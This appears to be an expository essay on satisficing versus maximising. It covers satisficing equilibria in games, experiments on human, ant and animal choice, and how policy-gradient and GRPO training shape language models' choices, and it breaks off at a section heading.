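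A group of maximisers need not even be consequentialist. In Nardo's example, Angelica and her cousin Tommy each have a cookie. If both are awake or both are asleep, they keep them. If only Angelica is awake, she takes both cookies. If only Tommy is awake, he gets them both into trouble, which we can count as 0 for each.

| | Tommy awake | Tommy asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Angelica awake | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
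| Angelica asleep | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Angelica's payoff. When both children are awake, neither gains by going to sleep, so this is an equilibrium. Both being asleep is not an equilibrium, because Angelica gains by waking up. The pair therefore accepts one profile and rejects another with the same payoffs, so it does not maximise any utility function of the children's payoffs.

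One reader asked whether the idea of a Nash sum was trivial. Nardo agreed that the mathematics is trivial, but defended the idea as a reason to describe agents by selection functions. If we described each player by a utility function or a quantifier, we could not always describe the group in the same way.

### Playing one of the top k responses

Pradelski and Tarbush define a satisficing equilibrium as a profile in which each player i chooses one of its kᵢ best responses to what the others choose. If every kᵢ is 1, this is a *pure* Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Larger values allow for the limited attention and search that lead a single agent to choose from its top k. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and Pradelski and Tarbush assume for simplicity that no player is indifferent between two responses.

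About 37% of games with many players have no pure Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose we draw every player's ranking at random. At a given profile, player i, who has mᵢ options, is playing a best response with probability 1/mᵢ, so all the players are doing so with probability 1/(m₁m₂…mₙ). Since there are m₁m₂…mₙ profiles, the expected number of pure Nash equilibria is exactly 1. In large games, the number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of having none is about e⁻¹, or 37%.

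Now suppose that at most one player, whichever it is, may play its second-best response. By the same calculation, this adds one expected profile for each player, bringing the total to n + 1. The probability that no such profile exists is then about e⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, which quickly becomes negligible as n grows. With 30 players and three options each, Pradelski and Tarbush's bound on the approximation error guarantees that at least 99.8% of games have such a profile. If the player is chosen in advance, the expected number of profiles is 2, and about 86% of large games have one.

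So a very small departure from maximisation is enough for an equilibrium to exist in almost every large game. The prediction is still informative, because most profiles are not equilibria. With ten players who each have three options and accept their top two responses, we expect 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 profiles, or less than 2%.

Some games nevertheless have no satisficing equilibrium for fairly large k. In one such game, two players each choose a number from 1 to 10. The first player prefers every response that makes the two numbers both odd or both even to every response that doesn't, and the second has the reverse preference. Each player's top five responses are the five numbers with the parity it prefers, so no pair of choices satisfies both players when k is 5.

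Every game with two players and ten options each has an equilibrium when k = 6, meaning that each player is satisfied with any of its top six responses. Each player is dissatisfied in four tenths of the profiles, so at least one is dissatisfied in at most eight tenths, and both are satisfied in at least two tenths. More generally, Pradelski and Tarbush prove that a game with n players, where player i has mᵢ options, always has an equilibrium if every kᵢ is at least mᵢ − ⌈mᵢ/n⌉ + 1 (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). If every kᵢ is at most mᵢ − ⌈mᵢ/n⌉, some game has no equilibrium.

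An equilibrium is also guaranteed when the players' interests are nearly aligned. Suppose the profiles have a common ranking such that, at every profile, each player's option is fewer than kᵢ places lower in that player's own ranking of its responses than in the common one. At the top profile in the common ranking, each player's option is its best response by that ranking, so it is among the player's own top kᵢ. In Pradelski and Tarbush's example, firms choose production methods and all want to avoid scarce inputs. When the inputs are equally scarce, each firm also likes to use the same method as a particular competitor. This second motive can leave the game with no pure Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium with k = 2 always exists.

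### Axioms and convergence

Pradelski and Tarbush give axioms for satisficing equilibrium modelled on Bezalel Peleg and Stef Tijs's 1996 axioms for Nash equilibrium. The approach uses three conditions on a solution, which is a rule that selects profiles from every game:

- **One-player games.** A player alone chooses one of its top k options. For Nash equilibrium, k is 1.
- **Consistency.** If the solution selects a profile and some players commit to their options and leave, it still selects the remaining players' options in the smaller game.
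- **Converse consistency.** If the solution selects the remaining players' options in every smaller game formed in this way, it selects the full profile.

These conditions are enough. If the solution selects a profile and all players but one then leave, the remaining player's option is among its top k responses, by consistency and the first condition. This holds for each player, so the profile is a satisficing equilibrium. Conversely, the solution selects every satisficing equilibrium in one-player games, and converse consistency extends this to games with two players, then three, and so on. The same argument works for any selection functions, if the first condition requires a lone player to choose an option its selection function accepts.

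If each player knows what the others will do and chooses one of its top k responses, the resulting profile is an equilibrium by definition. The players don't need to know each other's preferences.

Pradelski and Tarbush also study players who begin at an arbitrary profile and revise their options at random times. A player who revises picks at random from its top k responses to the current profile, but keeps its option if nothing has changed since its last chance to revise. Without this exception, a player with two acceptable options might switch between them forever. When every player's k is at least 2 and the number of options per player is bounded, the process settles at a satisficing equilibrium with probability 1 in all but a small fraction of games, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

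### The 11–20 game and the traveller's dilemma

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein devised a game in which two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each receives the amount requested, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. The best response to 11 is 20, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

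With k = 2, the equilibria are (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19). At (20, 20), each player could earn 39 by asking for 19, but 20 is still the second-best response. With k = 4, every pair of requests from 17 to 20 is an equilibrium except (17, 17). In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, people mostly made high requests, which is consistent with equilibria for k up to 4.

Slack leads to the opposite prediction because it limits the size of a player's loss, whereas the top-k rule limits the number of better options. The smallest ε for which the game has a pure ε-equilibrium is 8, and the only such equilibria are then (11, 12) and (12, 11). The player asking for 11 gets 31 and cannot do better. The player asking for 12 could gain at most 8, by asking for 20, although 12 is only the ninth-best response. At (20, 20), each player could gain 19, far more than the slack of 8 allows.

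The experiment is better evidence against slack than for top-k choice. Pradelski and Tarbush note that the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which players randomise, also fits the data, as do some models of noisy choice. They invented other games in which these theories make different predictions. In one, two brothers each write down a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers differ, the brother with the smaller number receives that many toys plus twelve, and the other receives his own number. If they match, each receives twice that number. With k = 2, the only equilibrium is (10, 10). A slack of 1 also predicts this, while Nash equilibrium predicts lower numbers.

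In the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, two players each request a whole number of dollars, here from 2 to 11. If the requests are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower request receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives the same lower amount minus $2. Each player wants to undercut the other by a dollar, so the only pure Nash equilibrium is (2, 2). But people in experiments tend to request large amounts.

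With k = 2, all ten pairs of equal requests are equilibria, including (11, 11), as are (2, 3), (2, 4) and their reverses. A player who matches a request of 11 gets 11, and only a request of 10 would pay more (12). Top-k choice therefore allows the high requests that people make, but it allows low ones too. Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that a further theory would have to explain why people settle on the high ones. Slack does equally well here, because with a slack of $1 the equilibria are exactly the ten pairs of equal requests.

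If the bonus and penalty rise to $5, a player facing a request of 11 does better by requesting 10, 9, 8 or 7 than by matching it. Matching is therefore the fifth-best response, and (11, 11) is an equilibrium only if k is at least 5.

Pradelski and Tarbush adapt the single-agent test for top-k choice to games. Their version finds the smallest k that fits a set of observations. They have not applied it because the existing experiments they considered give players too few options for it to be useful.

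### Comparing benefits with costs

Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, object to Simon's aspiration levels. If the level is too low, the agent gives up performance needlessly, and if it is too high, no option qualifies. A good level is hard to find without first working out what the best option can achieve, which satisficing is supposed to avoid. In a group, what satisfies one member may also depend on what satisfies another.

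They propose instead that an option is good enough when its benefits at least make up for its costs. Formally, each option x has a selectability S(x), its share of the total benefit, and a rejectability R(x), its share of the total cost. Each set of shares sums to 1, and the agent accepts x when

S(x) ≥ b·R(x).

The number b, called boldness, sets how much weight the agent gives to saving resources. If b is at most 1, some option always passes, because if every option failed, adding up the inequalities would give 1 < b. A second condition removes any option if another provides more benefit without using more resources, or uses fewer resources without providing less benefit.

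Stirling and colleagues describe this as comparing the good and bad sides of one option, whereas maximisation compares options with each other. But if we calculate the shares by dividing by the totals for all options, the other options also affect the result.

| Option | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Benefits and costs both total 10, so with b = 1 the agent accepts A and B. Without C, the benefits total 9 and the costs total 6. Option A then has 67% of the benefit but 83% of the cost, so the agent rejects it, which violates property alpha.

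With b = 1, the first condition is a form of better-than-average rule. The agent accepts an option when its benefit per unit of cost is at least the menu's total benefit divided by its total cost, which is the cost-weighted average of benefit per unit of cost. If all the options cost the same, the agent accepts those whose benefit is at least average.

With several players, selectability and rejectability apply to whole profiles. A group accepts a profile that passes the test, while each player judges its own options by adding up the shares of the profiles that contain them. The two judgements can conflict. In one example, each player has two options and accepts only the first at b = 1, but the profile combining those first options has a selectability of 0.28 and a rejectability of 0.30, so the group rejects it. The group accepts it if b falls to about 0.93. Stirling and colleagues suggest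 that the amount by which b must fall measures how much the players have to compromise.

Their treatment of the prisoner's dilemma associates selectability with each player's own interest and rejectability with harm to the group. The rejectability of mutual cooperation, α, is high when the players do not care about coordinating. The rejectability of mutual defection, β, is high when they will risk a long sentence to cooperate. Each of the other two profiles has rejectability (1 − α − β)/2. Selectability is β for mutual cooperation, 1 − β for mutual defection and 0 for the other two profiles.

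With b = 1, the group accepts mutual cooperation when β ≥ α and mutual defection when β ≤ 1/2. A player choosing alone cooperates when β > (1 + α)/3 and defects when β is below that level. If α is 0.1, the group accepts both profiles whether β is 0.4 or 0.3, but a player choosing alone cooperates at 0.4 and defects at 0.3.

In this equilibrium, unlike the others in this section, players do not respond to each other's choices, and a profile qualifies because of its own balance of benefits and drawbacks. Stirling and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model includes the players' attitudes to each other. However, the formulas do not include the lengths of the prison sentences, so an analyst can predict how changing the sentences would affect behaviour only by also specifying how the change affects α and β.

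### Moving towards better-than-average options

Players can also use averages to adjust their behaviour. Suppose a player chooses option i with probability pᵢ, and that, given how the others now play, option i has an expected payoff of uᵢ. The player's average payoff is ū = Σ pᵢuᵢ. Let

kᵢ = max(0, uᵢ − ū)

be the amount by which option i beats this average. In a 1951 paper, Nash used the adjustment

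new pᵢ = (pᵢ + kᵢ)/(1 + Σ kⱼ).

For example, suppose three options have expected payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the player chooses each with probability 1/3. The average payoff is 2, so only the first option beats it, by 1. The first option's probability rises to (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, and each of the others falls to (1/3)/2 = 1/6, even though the second option's payoff equals the average.

Unlike the earlier procedure of repeatedly dropping below-average options, this rule can also give weight to an option that the player has never used.

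The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic makes the same adjustment continuously:

dpᵢ/dt = kᵢ − pᵢ Σ kⱼ.

In the example, the first probability initially rises at a rate of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, while the other two each fall at a rate of 1/3. The dynamic can also describe a population in which pᵢ is the share of members who use option i.

The rest points of both rules are exactly the Nash equilibria, including those in which players randomise. At a rest point, kᵢ = pᵢ Σ kⱼ for every option. If Σ kⱼ were positive, every option in use would beat the average, which is impossible because the average is taken over those same options. So no option beats the average, and the player cannot gain by changing its behaviour. Conversely, no option beats the average in a Nash equilibrium, so nothing changes. *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (2023) proves the same result for the continuous dynamic when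 players have infinitely many options.

Nash used his rule to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The new probabilities depend continuously on the old ones, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves at least one set of probabilities unchanged.

Players who shift towards above-average options can therefore settle only where maximisers would, but they may never settle. *Evolutionary Dynamics May Eliminate All Strategies Used in Correlated Equilibria* (2009) studies a game that adds a fourth option to rock–paper–scissors. In some versions of the game, the fourth option is the only one used in any correlated equilibrium, a broader concept than Nash equilibrium. But from many starting points the fourth option earns less than the average, so its share keeps falling, and the population ends up using only rock, paper and scissors, which are not part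 of any equilibrium.

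## What people and animals do

An observer who sees only a menu and a final choice usually cannot tell a satisficer from a maximiser. Experimenters have therefore recorded what people looked at before choosing, or varied how hard the options were to judge.

### Recording provisional choices

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked students at New York University to choose among sums of money written as arithmetic. For example, "four plus eight minus three" would be worth $9. Each menu had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option had three or seven additions and subtractions. The experimenters knew which option was best, but the students had to work it out.

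In the main experiment, 76 students chose from 1,066 menus. They had two minutes for each menu and could change their selection at any time. The computer then picked a random moment, and whatever the student had selected at that moment counted as their choice. This gave students a reason always to select the best option they had found so far, so their selections provide a partial record of the search.

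A student who ends up with $12 when another option was worth $20 may have been satisficing and stopped at $12 without working out the other option's value, or may have been maximising and made a mistake after working out every option. We can tell which only from the record of the search. A satisficer's selections should rise in value and end once one reaches the threshold, whereas a maximiser who miscalculates should sometimes switch to a worse option.

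Most selections rose in value, and for 68 of the 76 students they rose more consistently than in 95% of random simulations. The experimenters then estimated one threshold for each kind of menu, shared by all 68 students. A rule of stopping above the threshold and continuing below it fitted between 78% and 90% of their decisions, depending on the menu, compared with 50% for students who stop arbitrarily. These percentages don't show how well the rule predicts new decisions, because the thresholds were estimated from the same decisions. Students also didn't simply search for a fixed time, since they stopped quickly when the first option they found was valuable.

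The experimenters compared this account with a model in which students examine every option but misjudge the values at random. The last two columns of the table show how often students missed the best option and how often the model predicts they would.

| Menu | Estimated threshold | Actually missed the best | Missed the best in the error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 simple options | $9.54 | 11% | 8% |
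| 10 complex options | $6.36 | 47% | 32% |
| 20 simple options | $11.18 | 26% | 20% |
| 20 complex options | $9.95 | 59% | 38% |
| 40 simple options | $15.54 | 38% | 25% |
| 40 complex options | $10.84 | 81% | 44% |

The error model predicts too few failures, even though it assumes very large errors. For 40 simple options, the standard deviation of the errors is about $3.50, while the average option is worth only $4. The model also predicts more switches to worse options than the students made.

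The method affected behaviour somewhat, because a selection made late in the two minutes was less likely to count. Students missed the best option 44% of the time in this experiment, averaged over the six kinds of menu, compared with 40% in an ordinary choice with the same time limit and 34% without a limit.

### How thresholds change with the menu

The table shows that thresholds fell when the options were more complex and rose when there were more of them. The theory of optimal search explains the first pattern, because complex options take more effort to examine, but not the second, because the optimal threshold for a known distribution is the same for menus of every size.

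We can measure the discrepancy by calculating the search cost that would make each threshold optimal. In the ordinary choice experiment without a time limit, the estimated thresholds for simple options were $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. For the experiment's payoff distribution, the formula c = E[max(X − r, 0)], where c is the search cost, X is an option's payoff and r is the threshold, gives a cost of about 32 cents per option in the small menu and 6 cents in the large one, even though the sums were equally difficult in both.

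Caplin, Dean and Martin suggest that students may have brought a rule of thumb from everyday life, where searching a large menu also teaches people what is available. In the main experiment, the best threshold falls during the two minutes because further search becomes less likely to affect the payment. The experimenters found no evidence that students lowered their thresholds, which supports the rule-of-thumb explanation.

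Thresholds can also change during a search. *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* (Van Baal, 2026) models the highest price a shopper is willing to pay, which moves towards the lowest price seen so far. For example, a shopper who wants to spend at most €600 on a refrigerator finds it for €800 and raises her limit to €700. She then sees it for €1,000 and raises her limit to €750, because the lowest price she has seen is still €800. Van Baal reports that the model performed well in an online experiment with more than 400 people.

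If shoppers base the most they will pay on the prices they have seen, sellers who all charge more can raise that limit, at least for a while. But an optimal searcher who is still learning about prices may also change their limit, so a changing limit alone does not show that someone is failing to optimise.

### A gradual stopping rule

Eye-tracking records search more directly. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues showed 41 hungry students sets of 4, 9 or 16 snack pictures and gave them three seconds to choose from each set. The students had already rated each snack from −5 to 5. At the end, they could eat the snack they had chosen from one randomly selected set.

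The students usually chose the best of the snacks they had looked at. They did so 76% of the time with menus of four and 69% of the time with menus of sixteen. Choosing at random among those snacks would have picked the best one 30% and 18% of the time.

When students chose among snacks under a time limit, a hybrid rule described their behaviour best: the probability of stopping increases with both the value of the best snack seen and the time elapsed. A strict satisficer's probability of stopping should jump from near 0 to 1 at some rating, but the students' probability rose gradually with the rating and never exceeded 50%, even when they still had at least a second left. Nor did they look at as many snacks as time allowed.

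Differences between people could explain part of this. If some students had a threshold of 2 and others a threshold of 4, the average probability of stopping would rise gradually even if each student followed a sharp rule. But these differences do not explain why students usually kept looking after seeing a snack with the highest rating. They may have done so because they lost almost nothing by looking further within the three seconds. According to Sandorf and colleagues, the eye-tracking study *A Satisficing Choice Model* also found that people kept searching after finding a satisfactory product, perhaps to confirm their choice.

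### Thresholds against noisy maximisation in wine choices

Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, compared a threshold model with noisy maximisation in a survey about wine. Three groups of about 500 people saw three, six or nine wines all at once. A fourth group of 424 people clicked to uncover up to nine wines one at a time. Everyone could also choose to buy nothing.

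In the threshold model, a shopper takes the first wine whose perceived value exceeds a threshold, and maximises with noise if no wine does. Noisy maximisation is therefore the special case in which the threshold is too high for any wine to reach. The table shows how much adding the threshold improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data. By convention, an improvement of about 2 is enough to justify one extra parameter.

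| How people saw the wines | Improvement, ignoring position | Improvement, allowing for position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 at once | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 at once | 56.8 | 1.4 |
| 9 at once | 186.2 | 0.002 |
| Up to 9, one at a time | 2.6 | 27.0 |

When people saw all the wines at once, they chose those on the left more often. A satisficer who reads from left to right would do this, but so would a maximiser with a bias towards the left. Once the model of noisy maximisation includes an effect for each position, adding a threshold barely improves the fit. The improvement is clear only in the fourth group, where the order of search is known.

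Even there, the improvement is small, raising the probability that the model gives to a typical choice by about 0.7% across 3,691 choices. However, a small improvement is weak evidence against satisficing, because the two models often predict the same choice. A good wine is likely both to pass a threshold and to be the best. When Sandorf and colleagues simulated shoppers who all satisficed, with noisy maximisation as their fallback, the threshold model raised the average probability of their choices by at most 1.6% with two options and 7.8% with fifty.

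The choices of the fourth group are also hard to interpret. In almost 60% of cases, people chose the last option they had uncovered, as a satisficer would, although they could have uncovered more. But in just over half of these cases, they chose to buy nothing without looking at any wines, perhaps because they were not interested in the task.

### A test from chess

Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, found that satisficing and noisy maximisation predict opposite effects on the other options when one good option becomes harder to evaluate.

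Suppose a chess player has three moves, A, B and C, each worth 10, and accepts any move that seems worth at least 8. The player misjudges each move by 1, so each seems worth 9 or 11 with equal probability. If A becomes more complex and the error in judging it rises to 4, A seems worth 6 or 14.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either player, all moves simple | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Maximiser, A complex | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
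| Satisficer, A complex | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The maximiser chooses A whenever A seems worth 14, which happens half the time. The satisficer looks at the moves in random order and takes the first acceptable one, so it chooses A only if it looks at A first (probability 1/3) and A seems worth 14 (probability 1/2). The extra complexity therefore makes the maximiser choose B and C less often and the satisficer choose them more often.

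Chess endgames with at most six pieces suit this test because computers have worked out whether each move wins, draws or loses if both sides then play perfectly. Salant and Spenkuch measured a move's complexity by the number of moves to checkmate and the number of replies available to the opponent. In a separate experiment with nearly 4,000 players, they confirmed that people judge moves less accurately when either number is higher.

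A study of about 227 million choices by 237,000 experienced players on the chess website Lichess found that when one winning move was more complex, players chose the other winning moves more often, as satisficing predicts. The study's test rejected maximisation for more than 80% of players with at least 1,000 recorded choices. The overall result was the same with either of two measures of complexity and in games with more time to think. A smaller set of tournament games gave similar results.

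One objection is that players may avoid a distant checkmate because they prefer quick wins. The researchers therefore repeated the test in positions where every winning move was more than fifty moves from checkmate, since players probably cannot rank such moves by speed.

Another explanation is harder to exclude. The test assumes that complexity makes a player's estimates more variable without changing their average. But a sensible player might trust a difficult analysis less and adjust the estimate towards the value of a typical move, which would make complex winning moves seem worse and complex losing moves seem better. The player could then produce the observed pattern while still choosing the move with the highest estimate. The chess data are therefore strong evidence against a common model of noisy maximisation, but not against every kind of maximisation.

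### Do people use an average as their threshold?

No published experiment appears to have tested the better-than-average rule directly in people. The closest evidence comes from Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, who tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski. They gave 48 subjects 100 problems each. In every problem, the subjects knew that the available payoffs lay between 1 and 100 but knew nothing else about them. They had three choices:

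- They could take the lowest payoff without paying anything.
- They could pay a fee K to receive the highest payoff.
- They could name a threshold and pay a fee k to learn whether any payoff reached it. They could repeat this with new thresholds, and then receive the lowest payoff that reached the highest successful one.

In Manski's theory, the agent wants to minimise its maximum regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best it could have achieved. To do this, an agent who satisfices should set each threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible for the best payoff, so that each answer halves the range. If k is 10, the agent should ask at most three times.

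Subjects often departed from the theory in deciding when to satisfice. They took the free payoff in 50% of problems, while the theory prescribed it in 17.5%. When the theory prescribed satisficing, they did so 61% of the time. Their thresholds were closer to the prediction but somewhat high, with first thresholds averaging about 59, compared with a midpoint of 50.5.

The midpoint of a menu's range can differ from its average. In a menu of 10, 9, 9, 6 and 0, the midpoint is 5 and the average is 6.8, so the option worth 6 is above the midpoint but below the average. Hey and colleagues could not compare the two thresholds because their subjects never saw the individual payoffs. The subjects also used thresholds to find out what was available, and halving the range is an efficient way to do that. *Explaining Satisficing Through Risk Aversion* (2019) tries to explain the same thresholds by assuming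 that subjects maximise expected utility and consider all payoffs in the range equally likely.

Van Baal's work on shoppers offers indirect evidence against the idea that a shopper's price limit follows the average price seen. If it did, a very high price would raise the limit. In van Baal's model, a high price does not raise the limit once the shopper has seen a lower one, because of the prices seen, only the lowest affects the limit.

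A direct test would let people accept several options from each menu, as in the laboratory study of 138 subjects described earlier. The experimenter could then add very poor options and see whether people began to accept mediocre ones they had previously rejected. People who follow the better-than-average rule should do so, but not those who use a fixed threshold or a constant slack.

### Maximisers and satisficers by questionnaire

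Psychologists have mostly treated maximising as a personality trait. In 2002, Barry Schwartz and colleagues introduced a 13-statement questionnaire that covers, for example, whether people have high standards for themselves and whether they check other radio stations while listening to one they like. High scorers count as maximisers and low scorers as satisficers. On average, higher scorers were less happy and more prone to regret and depression.

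Critics questioned whether the questionnaire measures a single trait. In 2008, Gergana Nenkov and colleagues found that its statements fall into three groups: searching for alternatives, finding decisions difficult and having high standards. A person can have high standards without finding decisions difficult, and difficulty in deciding could make people unhappy. The same year, Dalia Diab and colleagues devised another questionnaire that focused on the wish to choose the best. Its scores did not correlate with life satisfaction, so Diab and colleagues attributed the earlier finding to poor measurement.

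Both questionnaires ask about people's attitudes and habits rather than testing their choice rules. Someone with a very high threshold may search for a long time and say they never settle for second best, but still take the first option that reaches the threshold. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions* (2025) measures maximising from shopping records on Taobao, a large Chinese online marketplace, instead of self-description. But it defines maximisers as people who consider many alternatives, which a satisficer with a high threshold also does.

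### Nest choice in ants

Biologists face a similar problem with animals. An animal with a good nest or mate may have compared several, or it may have rejected each one below a threshold. The table shows what we would expect in three cases.

| Observation | Fixed threshold | Threshold that adapts to experience | Comparison of several options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the animal takes | Usually the last one inspected | Usually the last one inspected | Often an earlier one, after going back |
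| Response to the same option after a better one | Unchanged | Less likely to accept | Less likely to accept |

The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* lives in small colonies in rock crevices. When a colony's nest is damaged, scouts look for a new one and lead other ants to sites they accept. Colonies can choose a good nest over a poor one even when the good nest is nine times as far away, which seems to require scouts to visit both and compare them.

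In *Do ants make direct comparisons?* (2009), Elva Robinson and colleagues attached radio tags to ants and recorded which nests each one visited as the colony chose between a poor nest and a good one. Ants that found the poor nest first often moved on and found the good one, while ants that found the good nest first tended to stay. Ants that had visited both, and so could have compared them, had little effect on the colony's choice.

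An example with invented numbers shows how a colony can favour the better nest in this way without any ant comparing the two. Suppose searching scouts make 900 of every 1,000 visits to the nearby poor nest and 100 to the distant good one. A scout always accepts the good nest but accepts the poor one on only 1 visit in 20. The poor nest then gains 45 scouts and the good nest gains 100, so about 69% of the scouts that settle choose the good nest.

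In 2011, Robinson and colleagues showed by simulation that a threshold rule of this kind can reproduce the results of three earlier studies, including some that had seemed to show individual ants comparing nests. Their data also suggested that ants do not inspect several nests and then pick the best, but they could not rule out that an ant compares each nest with the previous one.

Other evidence suggests that individual ants sometimes compare nests. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt offered ants of a related species two nests with different advantages, together with a decoy that was clearly worse than one of them. The decoy changed the preferences of single ants but not of whole colonies. A fixed threshold would not explain why the single ants' preferences depended on which nest the decoy resembled.

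### Mate choice

When choosing a mate, females often meet males one at a time. A female could accept the first male above a threshold, or inspect several and return to the best.

Oliver Beckers and William Wagner (2011) tested mate-choice rules in a field cricket whose females prefer males that chirp quickly. They concluded that females use a fixed threshold with a "last chance" option, accepting the last male if none has reached the threshold. Rubinstein and Salant's model of satisficing from lists has the same fallback.

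Female sticklebacks do not judge males against a fixed threshold. Theo Bakker and Manfred Milinski (1991) showed females one male after another and found that a female responded more strongly to a male if the previous one had been less brightly coloured. She may remember and compare individual males, but a threshold that falls after each dull male would have the same effect.

Return visits are better evidence of comparison. Female satin bowerbirds visit several males at their bowers, the structures males build for courtship, and go back to some of them before mating. A female with a fixed threshold would have no reason to return to a male she had rejected, unless she had run out of others. But a female whose threshold had fallen during the search might return, so an observer needs to know whether she becomes less selective over time.

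## Whether trained AI systems satisfice

Researchers who study AI systems have an advantage over biologists, because they can test the same system on thousands of menus and can know how its developers trained it. But the training procedure, the training goal and the finished system's choices may each follow a different rule.

Suppose developers train a language model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one. The objective is to maximise the average reward, but in a common method, each update makes the model more likely to repeat any answer that scored above its current average. The finished model satisfices with respect to elegance, in that it may give any correct proof, elegant or clumsy, because both earned the same reward.

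### Learning from above-average actions

A policy gives the probability π(a) with which a system chooses each action a. If r(a) is the reward for a, the average reward under the current policy is r̄ = Σ π(b)r(b). A neural network typically computes a score η(a) for each action and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(η(a)) / Σ exp(η(b)).

Policy-gradient methods change the scores in the direction that increases r̄ fastest. Raising η(a) increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and reduces the probability of each other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

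∂r̄/∂η(a) = π(a)(r(a) − r̄).

The score of an action therefore rises if the action is better than the current average and falls if it is worse.

In practice, the system samples an action and changes its score in proportion to r(a) minus a baseline, usually an estimate of r̄. The baseline makes the updates less erratic without changing their average direction. If all rewards were positive and there were no baseline, the score of every sampled action would rise. But because the probabilities must sum to 1, actions with smaller increases would lose probability on average. The updates therefore depend on how each reward compares with the average, even without a baseline.

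A variant called the natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. Each score then rises at the rate r(a), apart from a constant that is the same for all actions, and the probabilities obey

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)(r(a) − r̄).

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this formula and identifies it as the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, where π(a) is the share of type a in a population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses the same connection to design a learning rule for neural networks.

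Take three actions with rewards of 10, 7 and 0 and equal starting probabilities.

| Time | Reward 10 | Reward 7 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.67 |
| 0.085 | 45.4% | 35.2% | 19.4% | 7.00 |
| 0.2 | 59.4% | 32.6% | 8.0% | 8.22 |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% | 9.40 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | under 0.01% | 9.86 |

The middle action starts above the average, so it gains probability at first. Its share peaks at about 35%, when the average reaches 7, and then declines towards zero. In the equation's solution, π(a) at time t is proportional to π₀(a)·exp(r(a)t), where π₀(a) is the starting probability. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a similar formula for systems that make a series of decisions. The ratio of the best action's probability to the middle one's grows as exp(3t), so the best action's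 probability approaches 1. Each update favours actions that beat the average, but the process maximises in the limit if the best action has some probability at the start. Unlike Nash's map, it cannot give probability to an action that starts with none.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that the ordinary gradient also ends with all the probability on the best actions. Their probability can fall at first, however. Suppose the policy chooses the 7 with probability 0.90, the 0 with probability 0.09 and the 10 with probability 0.01, so the average is 6.4. The scores of the 10 and the 7 both rise, but the score of the 7 rises fifteen times as fast because the system chooses it so much more often, so the probability of the 10 falls. If the developers stopped training at this point, the system would nearly always choose the 7, which is good but not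 the best.

### The group average and the finished model

*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and Singhal, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization as a standard tool for improving language models' reasoning. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the update compares each response's reward with the group average. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that this removes the need to train a second model to estimate the average.

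If the rewards in a group are 10, 7 and 0, the response worth 7 is 1.3 above the average, and the update makes it more likely. If they are 10, 10 and 7, the same response is 2 below the average, and the update makes it less likely. The standard method also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, though *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes that some versions omit this step. With the division, multiplying every reward by ten does not change the update.

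Some versions of the method also penalise the model for drifting away from its initial policy, as *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If the objective is the average reward minus this penalty, the best policy makes π(a) proportional to π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β). With β = 3 and equal starting probabilities, the trained system chooses the 10 about 71% of the time, the 7 about 26% and the 0 about 3%. The unpenalised natural gradient passes through these same probabilities at time 1/3, but the penalised system stays at them however long training lasts. It has no threshold, because it occasionally takes the 0 as well as the 7.

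A reward can set the threshold for which answers are acceptable. Suppose two correct proofs start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.6. If either proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, training with the natural gradient removes the wrong answers and preserves the ratio between the proofs, so their probabilities end at 0.75 and 0.25. The initial model thus determines how often each proof appears, much as salience does for Tyson's agent. Training with the ordinary gradient also removes the wrong answers but can change the ratio.

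### Do networks become maximisers by degrees?

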